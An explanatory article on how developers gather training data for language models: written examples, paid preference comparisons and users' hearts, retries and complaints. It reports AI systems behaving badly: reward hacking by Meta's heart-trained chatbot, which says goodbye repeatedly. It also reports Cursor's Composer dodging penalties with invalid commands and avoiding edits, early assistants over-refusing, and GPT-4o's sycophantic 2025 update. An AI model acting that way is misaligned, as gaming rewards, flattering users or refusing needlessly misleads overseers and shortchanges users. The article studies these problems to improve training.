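The model was less reliable on safety, for which it had 13 training examples. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but did worse when the harmful intent was implicit. For instance, it suggested a drug to a user who wanted to secretly sedate a neighbour's barking dog.

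Meta reached a similar conclusion with Llama 2. Its researchers set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and got notably better results from several thousand of their own, bought through data vendors. Some vendors' data produced much better models than others', so the researchers checked quality themselves. When they compared 180 of the annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's, they were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. Meta stopped collecting reference examples at 27,540 and shifted more of the annotators' effort to comparing answers. *Llama 2* doesn't report how often the model matched the annotators, so this check is better evidence of why Meta made that decision than of how the model and the annotators compared.

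These annotators were hard to find. Candidates took a timed test of grammar, reading and writing, answered questions about sensitive topics, and had to agree with Meta's staff on more than 26 of 31 quality questions. Finally, they wrote answers to at least six prompts for the staff to grade.

Later work suggests that LIMA's result applies mainly to chat. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers to maths questions, even though many were wrong and the maths version answered more questions correctly. A judge that rewards presentation can therefore make a small, polished dataset look more useful than it is.

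Similarly, the RLHF Book says that small, focused datasets can work well for chat that doesn't involve harder skills such as maths or code. For a strong general model, its rule of thumb is about a million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

### Open datasets written by people

Researchers without Meta's budget needed examples they could use freely. Databricks, a data software company, asked its own employees to write some. Simon Willison reported in *Free Dolly* that 5,000 of them contributed. By contrast, he wrote, other recent open models were trained on datasets drawn from GPT-3's answers.

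Databricks employees wrote prompts and answers in eight categories, including brainstorming, summarising and answering questions about a supplied text. The company told them not to use information from the web, except from Wikipedia. The dataset, databricks-dolly-15k, has 15,014 examples, according to TensorFlow's *databricks_dolly* page, and its licence allows commercial use.

OpenAssistant, another project from 2023, relied on volunteers instead. They wrote both the users' messages and the assistant's replies, and rated each other's work.

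Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 examples written by skilled human annotators. According to the RLHF Book, human-written datasets of this size gave the best results for a while after ChatGPT's release. No Robots is now useful for teaching. In one of the book's exercises, students use it to fine-tune a pretrained one-billion-parameter model. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and stops.

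### Editing and selecting answers

By 2024, Meta's annotators were writing fewer answers from scratch. They could improve a chosen answer for Llama 3 by rewriting it directly or telling the model what to change. Either method is easier than writing a new answer, and the result can be better than anything the model produced by itself.

Models generated most of the answers used in Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning. In a process called rejection sampling, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from the annotators, and the reward model picked the best one for training.

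Rejection sampling can also cause a model to lose skills. During work on Llama 2, a version trained only on the previous version's best answers got worse at writing rhymes. Meta solved this by including the best answers from all earlier versions in the training data.

Model-written answers need checking, too. Meta's largest Llama 3 model gained nothing from training on its own unchecked code, and sometimes got worse. The researchers ran the code and its tests, returned any errors to the model, and kept only solutions that passed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model corrected them. In another coding dataset, a strict quality filter lowered benchmark results because it mostly removed hard problems, so the team revised some of the answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

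People contributed least to Meta's fine-tuning data where examples were slow to write. Linguists and native speakers supplied only 2.4% of the multilingual data. For very long documents, Meta relied mainly on model-written examples, because reading tens of thousands of tokens to write one answer was too tedious for people.

### What experts still write

The RLHF Book reports that large sets of model-written examples now work best on most tasks. In its chapter on preference data, Lambert adds that, besides comparing answers, people now mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. The leading developers don't publish what share of the example answers people still write.

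Josh Dzieza of The Verge interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, for an article that 科技迷M (2026) carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). One interviewee joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they also wrote a rubric and an ideal answer, which the industry calls a "golden output". Each task took hours.

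Some workers also write out every step that led to their answer, in the style of a chatbot's written reasoning. For Llama 3's maths training, Meta had models write such steps and kept those that led to the correct result. A legal memo or an advertising campaign can't be checked so simply, which is probably why developers still pay people to show their reasoning.

Other workers look for "stumpers", requests that the best models fail. A model might solve advanced physics problems but give a traveller a route that changes between two train lines that never meet. Models no longer learn anything new from easy requests, so finding a good prompt can be harder than writing the answer.

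The most elaborate projects recreate a workplace. Lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play as a team in their own profession, with its own email, calendar and chat, and produce a hundred or more files. In one case, the team worked for an imaginary mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the files to set tasks that a model fails, then writes the ideal answers and rubrics. The workers usually don't know who the client is, so we can't tell from their accounts how developers use the material or how much of it they train models on.

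## How is a batch of comparisons collected?

A developer can use the same reference examples for several models, but comparisons become less useful as the model that wrote the answers changes. Developers therefore collect comparisons in a cycle. Annotators compare the current assistant's answers, the developer retrains the reward model and then the assistant, and the retrained assistant writes the answers for the next batch. According to Lambert, this makes buying comparisons much more rushed than buying written answers.

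### Choosing the prompts

The prompts determine which kinds of request the reward model learns about. If they come from users, a few heavy users could supply most of them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used at most about 200 prompts from each customer, dropped prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, and filtered out personal information. They also used each customer's prompts for either training or testing, but not both, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

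NVIDIA's researchers took the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference* from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT and sampled them to cover a range of topics, difficulty levels and languages.

Annotators can also write the prompts themselves. Meta's annotators did so for *Llama 2*, starting with fairly simple prompts and moving to harder ones as the model improved. Meta had them simply choose between two answers, mainly because this format allowed the greatest variety of prompts. In *Example RLHF guidelines*, sample instructions from the data vendor Mercor, specialists write prompts on assigned topics in their own field and should ask open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no ones. Open-ended questions encourage detailed replies, but a reward model trained only on such prompts would be trained on few cases where a single word is enough.

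### Sampling answers from the current model

Models then answer each prompt. A pair of nearly identical answers gives the reward model little to learn from, so Meta used two variants of Llama 2 and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* proposes that developers filter the answers before people compare them, partly to save human work.

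Most developers want on-policy data, meaning comparisons of answers from the model being trained or a closely related one.

Suppose the first version of an assistant writes very short answers. When asked how to boil an egg, it writes "Boil it for a while." On a second try it writes "Lower the egg into boiling water, wait eight minutes, then cool it under the tap." Annotators choose the second answer, and they choose the more detailed answer to most other prompts too. The reward model learns that more detail means a better answer, which is true of most of the comparisons it was trained on.

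Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant's answers more detailed. A month later, the assistant gives the same three steps followed by a paragraph on altitude and another on the history of egg timers. The reward model scores this version above the three steps alone, but annotators would prefer the three steps. The old comparisons are still correct, but they don't include any answers with too much detail, so the reward model needs comparisons of the new model's answers to learn where detail stops helping.

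Researchers dealt with stale comparisons before chatbots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) kept collecting comparisons during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 times. After an initial set, they gathered three quarters of the remaining comparisons in the first half of training. Collecting during training was important for summarising but not for simpler tasks that involved only style, so how fast comparisons go stale probably depends on the task.

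In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of an Anthropic assistant on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model, and the other came in equal parts from the original model, a system that picked the best of several answers, and newer RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. The newer answers may not fully explain this preference, because the researchers think their crowdworkers probably also got better during the project.

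More recently, *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) used 17 reward models to train the same assistant with PPO. The assistant, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reasonably good reward models raised this to around 60 if they started from the same model family as the assistant and had trained on similar prompts. The assistant did significantly worse when the reward model started from Llama Instruct, a related model that was fine-tuned differently, or had trained on a different mix of prompts. The choice of starting model had the largest effect. Some reward models with top scores on the paper's benchmark often failed to improve the assistant at all.

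Lambert cites this study as evidence for on-policy data, but the support is indirect. The researchers varied where the reward model came from and which prompts it was trained on, not how old the comparisons were, and GPT-4o rather than people had judged many of the comparisons. The study does show that a reward model can do well on a general test and still be a poor match for a particular assistant.

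Comparisons of other models' answers can still be useful. Meta mixed public datasets into its own data and saw no harm. All the answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference* came from 17 existing models, and NVIDIA used reward models trained on the dataset for RLHF.

### Writing the instructions

Annotators need to know what to do when good qualities conflict. Suppose a user asks how to get stuck bread out of a toaster. Answer A explains how to lever it out with a knife but doesn't mention unplugging the toaster. Answer B tells the user to unplug the toaster and turn it upside down but doesn't say what to do if that fails.

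Under Mercor's sample instructions, annotators rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. An annotator could therefore choose a more helpful answer over a more accurate one, but would have to explain the trade-off in writing.

For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A more helpful answer could still win if it met three conditions:

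- it was much more helpful
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task was not in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications or medical advice

An electric shock is more than a slight harm, so B would win. When two answers were about equally helpful, annotators considered which was more likely to harm the user, and marked a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

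Ouyang and colleagues say they didn't use this order for the training data because it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, a question they left for later work. They also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests might start refusing harmless ones.

NVIDIA avoided much of the conflict by having annotators skip any request for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice, even if the user presented it as fiction. For example, annotators would skip a parent's question about whether honey is safe for a baby's cough. This makes their job easier, but a reward model can learn little about such requests from the dataset.

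For the remaining prompts, NVIDIA's annotators prioritized overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity counted only if everything else was equal. The guidelines include an example about the 2024 European football championship, which Spain won in Berlin on July 14. One answer names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first answer because the user asked who won.

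Anthropic gave much looser instructions. It told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It also used a separate task for each. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

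The red-teaming comparisons caused problems in training. They taught the model what to avoid, but beyond the first turn they contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, because crowdworkers had steered the conversations toward harmful replies. Models could score high on harmlessness by flatly refusing, and some early ones recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They recommend that other developers have annotators choose the better reply rather than the more harmful one, though some crowdworkers got confused when asked to provoke harm and also pick the least harmful reply.

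Instructions often change during a project. OpenAI at first asked annotators whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but they had to guess how someone might use the text. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

### Selecting and testing annotators

OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them, whereas Anthropic chose workers based on what they had already done for it. Anthropic invited experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to chat with its models. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed those workers' conversations and kept working with the ones who wrote varied, sophisticated messages.

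Anthropic's researchers assumed that interesting writers would also be good judges. This looks doubtful, because crowdworkers and researchers later agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Besides Mechanical Turk workers, Anthropic hired people through Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour and found it easier to encourage careful work. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the comparisons.

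NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. For the first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, annotators had to take a training course and pass practice assignments before joining. By comparison, the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study had one hour of training.

Developers can also use test items, whose right answers researchers have settled in advance. They can use these items to screen applicants, as OpenAI did, or mix them unmarked into ordinary work to catch annotators who have become careless.

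A short test can fail good annotators, though. If the cutoff is 15 right out of 20 two-answer items, someone who guesses has only a 2% chance of passing, but an annotator who is right 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing. With 100 items and the same 75% cutoff, that annotator's chance of failing drops to about 9%. Test items also need clear answers, because an annotator who disagrees with the researchers on a close pair may simply have different taste.

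Another choice is how many people should judge each pair. If every annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Collecting three judgements per pair instead of one adds eight percentage points of accuracy but costs three times as much, and the same money could buy single judgements of three different pairs.

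NVIDIA collected three to five judgements of every pair. Anthropic instead prioritised variety in its conversations, hoping that many different ones would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Extra judgements help less when annotators share a mistaken belief, because then their mistakes aren't independent.

### The interface and the conversation

InstructGPT's annotators rated the answers one at a time, then ranked them all on another screen. OpenAI encouraged them to mark similar answers as ties and left the tied pairs out of training.

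NVIDIA's annotators also rated each answer first and wrote 50 to 250 words explaining its helpfulness rating. Then they chose between the two answers and gave a short reason. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use a chatbot.

Lambert describes designing these interfaces as "more of an art than a science". For example, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who are paid per task, told Anthropic's researchers that one type of model was slow to reply, so Anthropic raised the pay for those conversations.

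In Anthropic's and Meta's projects, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers, so nobody had to guess what the prompt meant. But someone who writes "My plan is good, isn't it?" might prefer the answer that agrees with them, and the model could learn sycophancy from that choice. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, with asking whether a different person should judge, and treats the question as open. A separate judge would be awkward in a live conversation, because the prompt writer can't continue until the judge has chosen a reply.

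Anthropic collected a comparison at every turn of a conversation, added the chosen reply to the conversation, and got about four comparisons from each one. A developer can turn these into four training examples, each containing the conversation up to that point. But long conversations then count many times over, and Lambert warns that this can bias the data if developers aren't careful.

NVIDIA collected one comparison per conversation, on the final reply. The earlier replies in its source conversations came from ChatGPT, and NVIDIA replaced them with replies from the models it was using. It kept the users' messages unchanged, so a follow-up question could refer to something that appeared only in the original reply. The researchers read about a hundred of these conversations and found that such problems were rare.

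### Six weeks of deliveries

Lambert describes the schedule of a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. Before it starts, the developer and the vendor agree on the instructions. The developer also needs working training code, tests for the model and a plan for using the data, or the comparisons may be out of date before anyone can use them. Annotators for maths and programming are in high demand, so developers have to book them weeks ahead. A developer whose model is late often can't postpone the work, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months in advance.

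The early batches are partly a trial. The developer finds out what annotators have misunderstood, narrows the goals and adjusts the method. It expects to throw out a larger share of them than of later batches.

With each delivery, the developer can run several checks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives examples:

- **Invalid pairs.** The researchers removed a pair if any annotator had marked both answers as invalid.
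- **Disagreement.** As in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the researchers kept the three closest judgements of each pair. They removed the pair if even those were more than 2 points apart on the scale from −3 to 3.
- **Position.** People may favour whichever answer appears first. The average preference was −0.003, which suggests almost no such bias overall.

Meta also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. A low score on this test could come from a poor reward model, poor data, or pairs of answers that are close in quality. Meta's final helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 81% of the time when they had called one answer "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when they were unsure.

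The developer then retrains its models. Anthropic added each round of new comparisons to its existing data, trained new reward models on the whole set, and used them to train new assistants. RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the assistant at once.

By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see its model improving. If it isn't, the contract continues anyway, and annotators may spend the last weeks comparing answers from a model the developer doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons they never used in a final model.

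Lambert doesn't give a price per comparison or say how many the $500,000 would buy. If it bought 50,000, each would cost $10. If the developer then threw out a fifth of them, each one it kept would cost $12.50, not counting the developer's own staff and computing costs.

### Three documented collections

Leading developers publish little about how they collect comparisons today. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The best public accounts describe two older projects and one open dataset made by NVIDIA.

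| | Anthropic (2022) | Meta (2023) | NVIDIA (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | About 162,000 | 1,418,091 | 40,476 |
| Workforce | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | Annotators from vendors, with more joining over time | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
| Source of prompts | Annotators | Annotators | ChatGPT users |
| Source of answers | Successive versions of its own assistant | Successive versions of its own assistant | 17 existing models |
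| Main checks | Researchers sampled annotators' writing | 1,000 comparisons per batch kept for testing | Three to five judgements per pair, with outliers removed |

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three stages. About 86,000 were between answers from its original model. For another 54,000, the model usually wrote 16 answers at a time and a reward model picked the best to show to crowdworkers. The last 22,000 came from RLHF models, which Anthropic updated about once a week for roughly five weeks. A reward model trained on all three stages correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices in the first stage, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. Bai and colleagues conclude from the decline that better answers are harder to tell apart.

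Meta saw the same trend on a larger scale. Its 14 weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, as more annotators joined and the existing ones worked faster. The average example, which includes the earlier conversation, grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, partly because Meta asked for more long conversations. Annotators called one answer "significantly better" less often over time, and the share of near-ties rose sharply. The later comparisons were still useful, because the reward models kept improving with more data until the project ended.

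Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately. In the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it expected people to prefer the safer answer. Both answers were safe in 47% of the remaining pairs, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. In the other 35%, both answers were unsafe, so even the preferred one was an answer the model shouldn't give.

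NVIDIA's dataset is much smaller, but it has several judgements per pair and covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and programming questions, and Translated, a language services company, supplied those for the non-English questions. Scale AI's annotators most often called one answer "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better", and their judgements of a pair often averaged out to a tie. The researchers suggest that Scale AI might have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts were also older and perhaps easier, which could have made the answers more alike. Because the two vendors worked on different prompts, it's not possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

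## How do users' reactions differ from annotators' rankings as training data?

A developer waits weeks for the comparisons it buys from annotators, but users of a popular assistant react to its answers all day without being paid. Most users aren't trying to evaluate the assistant, however. They react because they want a better answer or are pleased with the one they got, so the developer has to work out what each reaction means.

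### What users reveal

Explicit user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or an emoji reaction, is rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot left a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

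Implicit user feedback is much more common than explicit feedback. It includes retrying, editing or copying an answer, complaining about it, and coming back to the product the next day. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched the messages people send after an answer for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. In 30 of 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, the first follow-up message contained feedback. Very little of it was praise. They defined feedback broadly, though, so a request to label a chart's axis counts as negative.

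| | Paid comparisons | Explicit user feedback | Implicit user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Annotators whom the developer or vendor has selected | The few users who choose to react | Most people who keep using the product |
| What they know | The developer's instructions, but not always what the prompt's author wanted | What they wanted, but often not whether the answer is true | What they wanted, and sometimes whether the answer worked |
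| What is missing | What happens when someone uses the answer | The reason and, with a thumb, a second answer | A clear verdict |
| Volume | Thousands to over a million | A tiny share of a very large number of messages | Several signals in many longer conversations |
| Cost | Wages and the vendor's fee | No wages, but requests for feedback can annoy users | No wages, but someone or something has to interpret it |
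| Typical distortion | Tastes and shortcuts that annotators share | Friendly or agreeable answers do too well | Silence or a change of topic can look like a verdict |

### Why a retry is ambiguous

Users may press retry for different reasons, but the developer sees the same click each time. Suppose a user asks for a birthday message for a colleague, and the assistant writes "Happy birthday, Priya! I hope there's cake and a quiet inbox." The user may press retry because they find the message too jokey, because they like it and want a second one to choose from, because they have remembered that Priya is on leave, or because they think the app has frozen.

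These other reasons can make retries an unreliable sign that an answer was bad. If 200 of 1,000 answers are bad, and users retry 40% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, they will retry 80 of each. A developer who treated every retry as a rejection would then be wrong half the time. The 840 answers that nobody retried would still include 120 bad ones.

A lack of reaction is also ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, an open example of training on code suggestions, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

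A written follow-up usually contains more information, but a person or model has to find the feedback in it. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini do this in conversations that two researchers had already labelled. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found just 36% of all the messages containing feedback. The two researchers mostly agreed with each other, so a careful reader can usually identify the feedback.

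Praise can be misleading too. In both of the chat collections the researchers studied, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these conversations, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Complaints were more informative, because less than 3% of the answers users complained about were refusals. The share was also below 3% among answers that drew no complaint.

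### Training on hearts

Meta's study is the most detailed public account of training a large chatbot on its users' reactions. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit feedback, although users have to press and hold a message to leave one. They chose hearts partly because users who left them tended to come back. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to react and to return, so these figures don't show that answers that earn hearts make users stay.

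The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a user would leave a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts from 0.1% to 10%, since a model could otherwise be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, including good answers that nobody reacted to. The finished model scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

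It was good at predicting how versions of the chatbot would differ in hearts. The researchers used it to score the answers of ten earlier versions to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of hearts when Meta had tested those versions on users. The correlation was 0.95. However, ten versions is a small sample. Meta also had not trained any of them to earn hearts, and a score can stop being a good guide once a model is trained to raise it.

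To test the effect of such training, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with different weights on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
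| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The answers became more cheerful, but not longer. Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero, so the differences between scores are more meaningful than the percentages. At the largest difference, 0.25, an annotator would have a 56% chance of preferring the more helpful answer.

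The increase in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to a user typing gibberish.

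The researchers also tested how much it matters that a heart or thumb applies to only one answer. They took Anthropic's public comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the difference shrank with more data. This suggests that single-answer labels are usable, but the labels came from annotators who had seen both answers, so the test didn't measure how much harm the noise in real reactions does.

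### Turning complaints into comparisons

If a user complains about an answer and then likes the revised one, the two answers form a natural preference pair, but such pairs are hard to find. *DRIFT* uses WildFeedback, a dataset of about 89,000 WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 labelled users as satisfied or dissatisfied. Users were dissatisfied in 12% of the conversations and satisfied in 5%, but only 491 conversations had a complaint that led to a revised answer the user liked.

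The DRIFT method therefore needs only the complaint. After a short first round of training on the 491 pairs, it works like this:

1. Keep the answer that the user disliked as the rejected one.
2. Show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, and have it write a new answer.
3. Treat the new answer as the chosen one and train on the pair with DPO.
4. Repeat with fresh answers from the improved model.

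Nobody checks that the new answer is better. DRIFT relies on the model having improved since the original chats and having the complaint as a guide to what to fix. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers.

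A rival method treated praised answers as the preferred ones in training, and its WildBench score fell to 37.9 after two rounds. Older OpenAI models had written those answers, so the method may have made a newer model more like an older one. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that complaints make better training data than praise. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) saw a similar result in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* when they trained a small model to imitate all the answers in WildFeedback. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

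Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, also make pairs from complaints, but first turn each complaint into rules. For example, if a user says that a news report about a research paper is too technical and ignores the social impact, the rules are to use an accessible news style and emphasise real-world effects. The model then rewrites its answer to follow the rules, and the original and rewritten answers form a pair.

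Their method, UNO, also tries to estimate which feedback is safe to learn from. The model predicts the rules from each request alone, without the user's feedback. If its predictions are close, the feedback probably asks for a modest refinement, and UNO trains an add-on to the model to give such answers directly. If they are far off, the feedback may contain information the model lacks or may be nonsense, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. UNO then trains a critic that suggests changes to the model's drafts. This limits the damage from bad feedback, but the most surprising feedback, which could be the most valuable, affects answers only through the critic's suggestions.

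### Learning from the follow-up message

A thumbs-down counts against an entire answer, whereas a message such as "shorter please, she's six" specifies what to change. To test whether this extra information helps, Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with or without access to the complaint. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those answers.

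| Training data from WildChat | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and hurt on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more detailed. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench users already say clearly what they want, and a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow their instructions less closely. For instance, a model trained on many answers expanded after complaints might add detail nobody asked for.

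They also ignored the content of the feedback and trained only on whether it was positive or negative, using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single labelled answers. This raised three of the four scores with data from WildChat, but Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with data from the other collection.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message without writing a new answer. The model reads its original answer twice, once after the request alone and once after the request with the follow-up message added. Each token then gets a training signal:

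signal = log p(token | request, follow-up, earlier tokens) − log p(token | request, earlier tokens)

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. Suppose the model gave the comma a probability of 60% before seeing the complaint and 3% after. The comma's training signal is log(0.03/0.6), or −3.0, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 80% to 82%, the signal for that word is only 0.02. The model therefore learns to keep "YES" and drop the rest.

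This method also filters out some of the noise. If the user's next message is about something else, such as a sum, the two readings give similar probabilities and the model hardly changes. The method can't use clicks on a retry button, because they contain no words.

The researchers trained several models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard prompts. When they used a random sample of WildChat instead, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7 and its score on the hard prompts fell to 13.4, so filtering for conversations with clear feedback still helps. The method also treats a fair correction the same as an attempt to wear down the model's safeguards. If a user responds to a refusal with "stop being so cautious", training could make the model less likely to give that refusal.

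All these methods can pool feedback from people who want different things, so one user's request for shorter answers may cancel out another's request for more detail. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) instead keep each user's feedback separate and don't retrain the model. A single follow-up may only be the next step in a task, so they look for changes that recur across a user's conversations. In each conversation, they record the model's internal activations for its first answer and for a later answer that takes the user's feedback into account. They average the differences across conversations and add the result to the model's activations when that user asks something new.

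With 40 simulated users, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, from 1,364 to 1,605. A gap that size means winning about 80% of direct comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that their method could adapt a model to one simulated user. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original. In both studies, language models played the users and judged the answers. Real people are less consistent and may take much longer to reveal what they like.

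### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors get unusually direct feedback, since a programmer either uses a suggestion or doesn't. The editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts what the programmer will do next and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab on what users do with its suggestions.

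In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to withhold a suggestion that is less likely than that to be useful. The company sends an updated model to users, collects their reactions and has data for the next update within two hours, which keeps the data on-policy.

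The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests didn't change, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was therefore fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. An edit that stays in the code is probably better evidence of quality than a heart, because the programmer has had time to run the code.

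Composer still found ways to hack the reward. At first Cursor discarded any example in which Composer sent a tool an invalid command. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't punish it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

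### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

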